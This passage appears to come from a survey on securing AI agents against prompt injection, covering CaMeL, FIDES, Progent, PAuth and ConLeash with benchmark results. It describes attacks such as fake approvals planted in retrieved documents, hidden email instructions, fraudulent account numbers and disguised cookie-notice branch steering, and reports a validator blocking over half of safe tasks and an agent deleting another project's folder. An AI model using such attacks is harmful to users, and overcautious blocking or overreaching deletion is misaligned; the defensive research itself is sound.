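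A second attack left the real Validator in place and put a fake approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator, which ran on gemma4:31b, never approved an unsafe task, even with both checks off. But it became overcautious, blocking 59.3 per cent of the safe tasks without the two checks and 49.1 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding a filter that removed fake approvals reduced the share of safe tasks blocked to 7.4 per cent. The Validator then approved 4.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks, but the checks in front of the Executor stopped them. The fake approvals were blatant, so subtler ones might have worked more often.

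If the keys are safe and every agent signs its own step, a chain of signatures proves who passed the request to whom, but not that the request serves the person at the start of the chain. Prasad and colleagues write in their draft that a valid chain doesn't imply that the content of a request is "safe, correct, or policy-conformant", and that the service receiving it must still do its own checks.

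Safin and colleagues' policy wouldn't necessarily fill this gap for payments, because it received only the proposed action and the data the action would touch. If the office manager's finance sub-agent may pay invoices, such a policy might be unable to distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to the stranger. Every agent in the chain could also have signed honestly, because each one did pass the request on.

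## Tracking where data came from before a tool acts on it

A payment request can carry a valid signature from every agent that handled it and still contain an account number that a stranger wrote. To catch this, software has to record where each value in the request came from and check that record before the payment tool runs. Computer scientists call this information-flow control and have worked on it since the 1970s.

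*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts information-flow control with access control, which only allows or denies an agent's use of a resource. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, updates them as a program copies and combines the data, and enforces rules about where labelled data may go. When the stranger's account number reached the payment tool, it would still have a label tracing it to the stranger's email.

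Language models make it difficult to track where data came from, because anything a model writes may depend on anything in its context. Once an agent has read a stranger's email, a cautious system has to label all the model's later output as untrusted, including the tool calls the user wanted. Several recent designs avoid this by keeping the email away from the model that chooses the actions.

### Two models and a controller

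In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model has no tools and reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider may have written. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and displays it to the user when the privileged model requests it. Instructions hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but they can't cause a tool call, because the model that requests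 tool calls never receives them.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and one mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Willison's dual-LLM design also had a gap he hadn't noticed. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so anyone who can edit the notes may be able to change which address it returns. The controller would then send the document to an attacker even though the privileged model's plan was correct.

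### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind described this gap and CaMeL, a system meant to close it. CaMeL's privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, including its calls to tools and the quarantined model.

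The interpreter keeps provenance labels on every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that these labels record a value's sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

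Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the paper's example about Bob. Suppose that people outside the company can edit the meeting notes, and that only the user and Bob may read the document. The program would run like this:

| Step in the program | What the labels record |
|---|---|
| Find the notes of the last meeting | Outsiders may have written them |
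| The quarantined model extracts the document's name | The name came from the notes |
| The quarantined model extracts Bob's address | The address came from the notes |
| Fetch the document | The user and Bob may read it |
| Send the document to the address | The policy checks the labels before the email goes out |

A reasonable policy might allow the email if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, or if the recipient is already allowed to read the document. Bob's real address passes because he can already read the document. If someone has replaced his address with their own, the email fails both tests, and the system can refuse it or ask the user. Checking the recipient's permissions also helps if the notes name the wrong document, because Bob may not be allowed to read that one. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's mail, it has no effect because the program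 has no step that forwards mail.

The same design should have stopped the leak through GitHub's server. If a user asked the privileged model to look at the open issues in a public repository, it would write a program that reads and summarises them, and no text in an issue could add a step that opens a private repository.

CaMeL's name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are labels on data, which Willison calls tags, rather than Hardy's unforgeable references. Holding a labelled address does not give a program the right to send email. The interpreter already has that right and can use it for any address, so CaMeL leaves the agent's ambient authority in place and relies on policies to restrict its use. If a policy is missing or too loose, the call goes through with the user's full authority.

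### Tests on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence on CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat system, a bank and a travel service, and gives the agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. To test security, it plants instructions in data the agent will read, and pairs each task with every attacker goal in the same setting. Code checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 35 attacker goals and 949 pairs.

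CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" this benchmark. Later tests support them on security but show that CaMeL often fails to complete ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL resisted all 629 attacks in the test set. Without any attack, it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the system that the paper introduces.

When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Another 22 failed because the model's program didn't do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably reduce these failures. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 more, and a stronger model may not help much with those.

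A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise the injected text over six rounds, learning only whether each version had worked. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, this raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28 per cent. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, which makes sense because rewording untrusted text doesn't change the label that marks its source. However, CaMeL also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

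### FIDES

Microsoft researchers kept the ordinary agent loop and used labels to decide what the planning model may see. Their system, FIDES, comes from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Each value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing the people who may read it. A combination of two values is trusted only if both parts are, and only people who may read both parts may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one message and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a text that combines them are

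{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

FIDES can then enforce two rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, goes ahead only if everything that led to it is trusted. A tool may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule doesn't stop a stranger's text from triggering an email, but it limits what that email can reveal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lets a tool send data out if the call satisfies either rule.

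When a tool returns something less trusted than the planning model's context, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policies restrict what it can do next.

A system can limit a quarantined model's answer to yes or no. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model needs only that one bit to choose its next step, and it can fill in the event from a variable it never reads. A policy may accept this small amount of influence from outsiders. Researchers call such a decision to trust selected data "endorsement."

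The FIDES team measured the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Labels alone work badly when the model reads everything itself, as the middle row shows. Hiding data raised task completion by about 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But averaged over the four settings, GPT-4o with FIDES completed 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the unprotected agent.

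On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies, and none succeeded against FIDES with them. Both figures exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had misclassified. The zero also depends on how they labelled the data, because they marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targets it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it would have to decide which fields outsiders can influence.

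### What the labels guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that nothing the agent reads can add a tool call to the program. Outside text can still affect which branch the program takes and change the values passing through it, within the limits the policies set.

This works only if the user's request is trustworthy, the tools' results have correct labels, the interpreter tracks every way in which one value depends on another, and the policies refuse the harmful calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial request as a gap. If someone persuades a user to paste a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model will treat it as the user's own.

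The agent's displayed answer also needs a policy, because EchoLeak sent data out through an image in an answer. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) had to extend CaMeL's policies to cover this route.

CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its label tracking is sound. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its label tracking is sound. Roughly, the theorem guarantees that changing data an observer shouldn't learn about doesn't change the probabilities of what that observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted data and the actions it shouldn't influence. A programmer can make exceptions only with an explicit endorsement, which a reviewer can find in the code.

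An agent written in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. Turning those policies on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. The proof covers the language and its interpreter, so somebody still has to label the tools' results correctly and decide what to endorse.

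### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A lead agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

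The lead agent's program didn't change, but it inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that sent the email. The label disappeared at the handover, as the user's read-only limit did in the invoice summary example.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data. In tests of five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs with no defence, 0.2 per cent with separately protected agents, and none with multi-CaMeL.

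For Claude Fable 5, one of the two strongest models tested, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 1.5 per cent to zero. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without any defence, so the test can't show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. GPT-5.5 may still need CaMeL, because *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

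The results on task completion are more encouraging than the earlier ones. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the rate for those two by less than one further point. But the researchers ran these tests without policies, so the figures measure only the effect of planning without seeing the data. If policies reduce completion as much as they did in Garby and colleagues' test, the total reduction is considerably larger.

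### Tasks whose next step depends on the data

The most serious practical objection is that people often don't know what steps a task needs until they have started it. For example, a checkout page may require the buyer to log in first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks of this kind involving shopping, GitHub and daily errands. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, although three of those models completed more than half without a defence.

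Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so the zero is weak evidence about ordinary work. Some of them also designed DRIFT, a competing defence that did better. It is unclear how often such tasks come up, even within AgentDojo. Li and colleagues count 6 of the 97 tasks as needing new plans along the way. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply about 20 in which the correct steps or answer depend on what the agent finds, though some of those need only a choice between steps that a program could list in advance.

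One response is to write programs with more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program handled situations that didn't arise. The agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) still listed recovery from unexpected states as an open question.

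Other designs give up the strict split between planning and reading. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a sub-agent keep calling tools after reading untrusted data, and uses labels to restrict which calls it can make. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) checks the agent's code with a type system, which lets a single agent both plan and read. That agent completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, so the extra freedom hasn't yet produced an obvious gain there.

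Some requests would defeat any of these designs. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page, anyone who can edit that page can choose the agent's actions. Ma and colleagues found such requests the easiest to attack. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5 per cent of these cases, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the two groups of more specific requests. The labels would correctly identify the page as the source of the instructions, but the user asked the agent to follow them. Limiting the agent's permissions for that task would at least reduce the possible damage.

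### Wrong values in a correct plan

If the office manager asks the agent to pay the invoice in a particular email, and a fraudster wrote that email, the program follows its plan and pays the fraudster. Only a policy can prevent this, but a policy that refuses every account number found in an email would also block genuine invoices, just as ScopeGate's list blocks those from new suppliers.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies. None succeeded in CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how data influences the program's branches. Every other defence in the comparison let through 22.2 to 50 per cent of the attacks. According to the paper, writing complete policies is much harder in real settings.

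An attacker can also exploit branches that the planner wrote for good reasons, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Programs for web tasks usually include a step that closes cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as one. Clicking it took the agent to a site the attacker controlled. A policy can check an email's recipient, but a click's screen coordinates don't show what the click will do. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first model's interpretation of the screenshot. They expect any defence of this kind to work only some of the time.

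Labels also don't reveal whether a value, even one from a trusted source, has gone out of date since the agent read it.

### Writing policies and answering questions

Somebody has to write the policies and decide how to label each tool's results. Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 CaMeL policies for tools that change something, and labelling rules for another 46 tools, across AgentDojo's four small simulated settings. A large company has many more tools, and they change over time.

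The work may be less than these numbers suggest. FIDES used three generic policies for all four settings, and a tool's supplier could provide suitable labels once for all its customers. Nikolaou and colleagues also check CaMeL's programs before they run. For 22 of the 28 policies, the program alone is enough to determine whether it would break the policy. If it would, the privileged model receives an explanation of the problem and can rewrite the program before any tool has acted. The other policies depend at least partly on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. None of these measures helps if the policy itself is wrong.

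If a policy refuses a call, the system can ask the user instead of giving up. CaMeL's designers acknowledge the risk of user fatigue, and Willison warned in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Labels should reduce the number of questions, because the system needs to ask only when untrusted data reaches a sensitive argument or private data is about to go to the wrong person. There could still be many questions. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 harmless AgentDojo tasks. Asking the user about those would have interrupted at least one task in six.

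### Leaks that the labels miss

A program can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. If an agent emails a customer only when their balance is high, anyone who sees the email learns something about the balance. FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying of data but not what an observer can infer from the choice, order or timing of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues argue that a stronger guarantee would be too restrictive, because after reading anything confidential the agent could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

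CaMeL is designed to track this kind of influence, but Garby and colleagues found a case it misses. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich and then removes the mark if their balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so the interpreter never updates the mark's label. The mark now reveals that the balance is high but is still labeled public. An attacker who can only plant text in an email can't make the privileged model write such a program, because that model never reads the email. The model would have to write it by accident, so the flaw is harder to exploit than it first appears.

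Garby and colleagues also object to how CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on secret data, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this by not retrying, but its interpreter extends CaMeL's, so it inherits the missed dependencies. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation may therefore sometimes fail to keep untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent sends another.

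## Giving the agent only the permissions a task needs

Labeling an account number as coming from a stranger's email doesn't reduce the agent's authority, so CaMeL depends heavily on its policies. Hardy would instead limit the authority itself by requiring a program to hold a capability for each thing it uses. Nobody can then trick the program into using a capability it doesn't have.

### Why a capability keeps a deputy from being confused

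A capability combines a file's name with the right to open it, so it is always clear whose authority the compiler is using. Miller and colleagues argue that when a system passes names and rights separately, recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies.

*ACLs Don't* argues that access lists also fail once more than two principals are involved. Clickjacking, in which a web page tricks a visitor into clicking a hidden button on another site, exploits this weakness. When an agent pays an invoice, the principals are the office manager, the agent, the sender of the email and the payment service, so by this argument an access list at the payment service will not be enough.

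A program that holds several capabilities still has to keep track of what each is for. Miller and colleagues suggest that it label each one with its purpose when it arrives. It can do this only if the capability comes with a request that makes the purpose clear. This is easy for the compiler, because separate parts of its code use the two capabilities and nothing the user types can swap them.

A capability system also suits agents because it can give each running program its own set of rights. Access lists usually give rights to user accounts, because a list of individual running programs would need constant updating. With capabilities, two agents that work for the same person on different tasks don't each have to be given all the rights of that person's account.

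### Where the argument weakens for an agent

People who give instructions to an agent rarely include references to specific resources. An office manager who writes "pay this month's invoices" has named no accounts or amounts. Whatever turns that instruction into particular payments also chooses what the agent is authorized to do. If the model does this after reading the mail, a stranger who sent a message can influence the choice. Capabilities were meant to eliminate guessing about which authority to use, but here the guess still happens at an earlier step, when the permissions are chosen.

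The labels on capabilities are also less reliable. Suppose the manager gives the agent one capability for paying suppliers and another for refunding customers. The model reads both descriptions in the same context as the stranger's email, which may lead it to send the stranger a refund. This requires no forgery, because the manager granted the refund capability. Miller and colleagues' argument holds only if the deputy uses each capability for its intended purpose, and nothing inside a model enforces that. Two agents with one capability each would be safer, provided they can't freely pass requests to each other.

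One part of Hardy's remedy still works. An agent can't use a right that nobody gave it, however badly a stranger's text misleads the model. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* makes this point about credentials, which an agent cannot misuse if they never enter its context. So it helps to grant few rights, and to choose them before the agent reads anything a stranger may have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model predicts which permissions the task needs before any repository text is available, and ordinary software turns the prediction into an upper limit on the permissions of the agent and its sub-agents.

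Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the permissions a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose the more powerful tool in over 30 per cent of cases.

According to Surapani and colleagues, least privilege has to restrict an agent's tool calls to those the current step needs. It also has to limit which tools the agent can see, the argument values, how much of the output returns to the model, and what a sub-agent receives. Most of the work so far concerns the tools and their arguments. Each of the four systems below checks the model's calls against permissions narrower than the user's own. None of them gives the model the unforgeable references that Hardy's remedy calls for.

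### MiniScope and the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The agent submits a plan listing the methods it needs to call, such as reading or deleting a message. MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any new ones once, for the session or permanently. It then checks every call and attaches the user's real credential only if the call passes, so the agent never holds the credential.

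Finding the smallest set is harder than it sounds because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost, based on the number of methods it allows, and sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

while making sure that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan.

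A solver suits this task better than a language model does. Zhu and colleagues tested five language models on it. The three commercial models matched the solver's answer in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and the two open models in 20 to 34 per cent. When the commercial models were wrong, they had mostly chosen scopes that allowed too much. The user requests were synthetic, but the methods and scopes came from ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom.

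Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to such services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read features, but its scopes covered 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and they allowed it to change and delete mail.

Counting methods is a crude way to measure privilege, though. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events in general allows fewer methods than the scope for reading only public events. MiniScope therefore ranks the general scope as narrower, even though it exposes more of the user's calendar. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique. Two sets of scopes might have the same score but allow quite different actions.

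More seriously, MiniScope doesn't restrict what an agent does within a scope. An agent allowed to send mail can send it to anyone, so text from a stranger could still determine the recipient. Zhu and colleagues accept this so that users have fewer questions to answer. Even so, in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18 to 60 per cent of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

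### Progent and rules about arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts an agent's tool calls with rules that cover the arguments as well as the tool. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions, such as the recipient being a particular address. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. That policy can be too narrow when the request depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so the agent now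 needs permission to read mail and post messages.

Progent lets the model propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more, but a solver checks each one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, including one that replaces one permitted recipient with another, even though the new policy allows no more calls than the old one. In the example, the permission to read mail and post to Slack needs approval, but a later change that restricts the Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't. One of the emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model responds by writing a policy that allows this, the solver classifies the new permission as an expansion, and the person or rule in charge of approvals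 can refuse it.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on Agent Security Bench. The GPT-4o agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

These results test the solver less than they appear to. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's check didn't stop anything. The low attack rates came from GPT-4o writing sensible policies and the software enforcing them. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which cut the attack rate to 2.5 per cent without later updates. Injected text aimed at the policy-writing model raised the rate only slightly.

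No attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But this is unsurprising, because the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would reject any malicious address. The reviewer's workload might be manageable, since only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions. That share was probably lower because Progent allowed a set of harmless read-only tools for every AgentDojo task.

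### PAuth, from a sentence to a payment

MiniScope and Progent place their checks near the agent, but the service it calls still receives a broad credential. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which each service determines for itself which calls the user's task requires.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. The user signs the text of this request so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy. At Chase, a language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that leads to a call on Chase, which Sharma and colleagues call a "slice". It amounts to this:

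- Chase may transfer money from the user's account to Citi's account.
- The amount must be the Citi balance divided by 4.
- The balance must be over $1,000.

Chase doesn't know the balance yet, and it has no reason to trust the agent's word. So when the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns it in a signed "envelope" that also records which query produced it. Suppose the balance is $1,200. The agent passes the envelope to Chase with its request for a transfer. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, and calculates that the payment should be $300.

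| Call the agent makes | What Chase does |
|---|---|
| Pay Citi $300 | Makes the payment |
| Pay Citi $301 | Refuses unless the user approves, because the amount is wrong |
| Pay $300 to John | Refuses unless the user approves, because the recipient is wrong |

An OAuth scope for transfers would have allowed all three. A narrower scope couldn't have specified the right amount, because nobody knew it when the user made the request. PAuth's permission ends with the task. Of the four systems, PAuth is the closest to Hardy's idea, because Chase can tell from the request and its envelopes why this particular payment is legitimate.

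Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. Some calls changed an amount or a recipient, while others used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all 634. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without any questions to the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to something like a file or a message, so PAuth had to ask. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without questions.

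The stranger's invoice belongs with those 29 because a model has to find the account number in the text of an email. PAuth treats anything a model extracts this way as unpredictable and prompts the user. Alternatively, the agent can read the email first, put the account number into the request, and have the user confirm the highlighted number before signing. Either way, the office manager has to notice that the account is wrong.

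Each service also has to run a language model and read the user's whole request, including the parts meant for other companies. Sharma and colleagues answer that a service can't check whether an agent is following a task unless the service can see that task. If a website doesn't adopt PAuth, a company could run a trusted proxy that does the checking and holds the OAuth tokens, but then security depends on the proxy.

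### ConLeash and consent with limits

Many agents ask the user to allow a tool once or always. "Always" covers every future call to that tool, whatever its arguments. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which offers choices in between. If an agent tries to search for prices in a sales folder, the user can allow searches in that folder only. If the agent later tries to search the whole home directory with the same tool, ConLeash asks again.

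To decide whether a call falls within an earlier permission, ConLeash has a model describe the call by four properties: where the data comes from (*i*), where it goes (*o*), whether it is sensitive (*s*), and what effects the call has (*E*), such as reading or deleting. A rule that the user has accepted has the same four parts, and ordinary software compares them:

(*i*, *o*, *s*, *E*) ⊑ (*i*′, *o*′, *s*′, *E*′) if *i* ⊑ *i*′, *o* ⊑ *o*′, *s* ⊑ *s*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′,

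where ⊑ means "is no broader than". A user who has allowed reading in a folder has therefore not allowed deletion there. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project folder to outsiders. A model translates these into rules that override any permission.

On ConsentBench, a set of 984 sessions that a model generated and the researchers reviewed, ConLeash caught all 1,440 calls that went beyond what the user had allowed, and 341 of 356 violations of prohibitions. Some of the misses involved distinctions its rules can't express, such as whether a meeting guest works for the company.

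The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary. "Always allow" caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges whether a call is risky, caught six. In one session, auto mode let an agent working on one project delete another project's folder, approving the deletion as a local file operation.

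Li and colleagues defined a crossing by ConLeash's own boundaries, and they acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose. The user might have approved many of the 291 calls, so it would be unfair to conclude that auto mode misses 98 per cent of dangerous calls.

A user study of ConLeash had 16 participants, only three of whom said they usually read permission prompts carefully. Participants chose a limited form of "always allow" in 46.3 per cent of their decisions, compared with 13.3 per cent for the unlimited form in the ordinary interface. They seem willing to give lasting permission if it is narrow. The sample is small, though, and the study doesn't show whether people would still choose carefully after months of use.

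Speed may also be a problem. Comparing the rules took 8.2 milliseconds per call, but the model took 4.69 seconds to describe each call. Li and colleagues suggest that preparing and storing these descriptions in advance would remove most of the delay.

### Who writes the policy

All four systems use ordinary software for the final check, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. But each also relies on a model at some earlier point:

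| | Where the permissions come from | What a model can get wrong | What ordinary software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Published scopes and the user's approval | The plan, and so the scopes requested | The choice of scopes and the check on each call |
| Progent | A model, with any fixed rules that people add | The first policy and later changes | The rules, and the need for approval before an expansion |
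| PAuth | The user's signed request | The translation of the request | The match between each call and the translation |
| ConLeash | The user's answers and prohibitions | The description of each call and the translation of prohibitions | The comparison of each call with the rules |

Critics of model-written policies can cite *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were sensitive or unused. If both mistakes occur together, telling the model to be stricter might remove some of the excess permissions, but it would probably also block more legitimate work.

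An attacker may also be able to influence the policy. Surapani and colleagues object that a PAuth request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated one may ask for more than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. They argue that under OAuth, even a clear request to pay Bob $100 gives the agent permission to transfer any amount to anyone, and that an agent can read an ambiguous request back to the user for confirmation. PAuth does improve on OAuth here, but it trusts the user to review every request carefully before signing it.

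The paper's answer about translation errors is stronger, though it doesn't cover every case. PAuth blocks any call that its rules don't permit, so a bad translation will usually stop a legitimate payment. A bad translation would let an attacker's payment through only if it happened to contain the attacker's account number. But a translation can also leave out a condition. If Chase's model dropped the $1,000 threshold, Chase would pay $200 on an $800 balance, and the amount and recipient would match the slice. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks and found no such mistakes, but they had already made those tasks unambiguous.

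Shi and colleagues propose a different defence, called Progent. Its first policy depends only on the user's request and the tools, and nothing the agent reads afterwards can expand that policy without approval. This guarantee covers only changes to the policy. If the first policy is too broad, or the user approves a bad expansion, Progent will enforce a policy that permits too much. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both risks.

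ConLeash is more exposed in one respect, because its model must describe every call, including those the agent makes after reading a stranger's text. Li and colleagues concede that their guarantees apply to the description of a call and not to what the call does.

The alternative is for people to write the policies. Zhu and colleagues object that this takes security expertise, and that policies written in advance rarely cover everything an agent will need to do. The best evidence for hand-written policies comes from Shi and colleagues' own tests on Agent Security Bench, where they stopped every attack, while the model's policies let 3.9 per cent through. Most of the model's failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart either without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.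 A company that has vetted its tools would know this, but it would have to keep that knowledge up to date.

It makes more sense for people to write only the limits that should hold for every task, and for a model to choose permissions within them. A mistake by the model then can't grant more than those limits allow. Progent lets an organisation set fixed rules that the model's policy can't override. Noyan outlines a similar arrangement for companies, in which an employee's role sets the upper limit, a classifier selects what the current task needs, and company policy prohibits certain combinations of permissions. In the office manager's case, the fixed rules might cap each payment and require approval for any account the company hasn't paid before. A person would still have to decide whether a new supplier is genuine, but the agent could pay familiar suppliers without asking.

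We can't say which of the four systems works best. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommend measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped. The published figures for user burden use different units. Zhu and colleagues counted requests that needed confirmation, Shi and colleagues counted policy updates, and Sharma and colleagues counted tasks. Li and colleagues reported that 41.9 per cent of calls in their user study went through on an earlier permission.

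## When the world changes between an agent's check and its action

An agent can hold only the permissions its task needs and still do the wrong thing, because the fact that justified an action may stop being true before the agent acts. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500 on the airline's page. While the model works out its next step, the price rises to $700, and the agent then clicks the buy button. No third party's text misled the agent, and it used the user's authority for the task it was given.

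Jiang, Liu and colleagues built this ticket page in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) to test browser agents. The page after the click doesn't show the new price, so the agent has no later chance to notice the change.

### Why agents leave a longer gap

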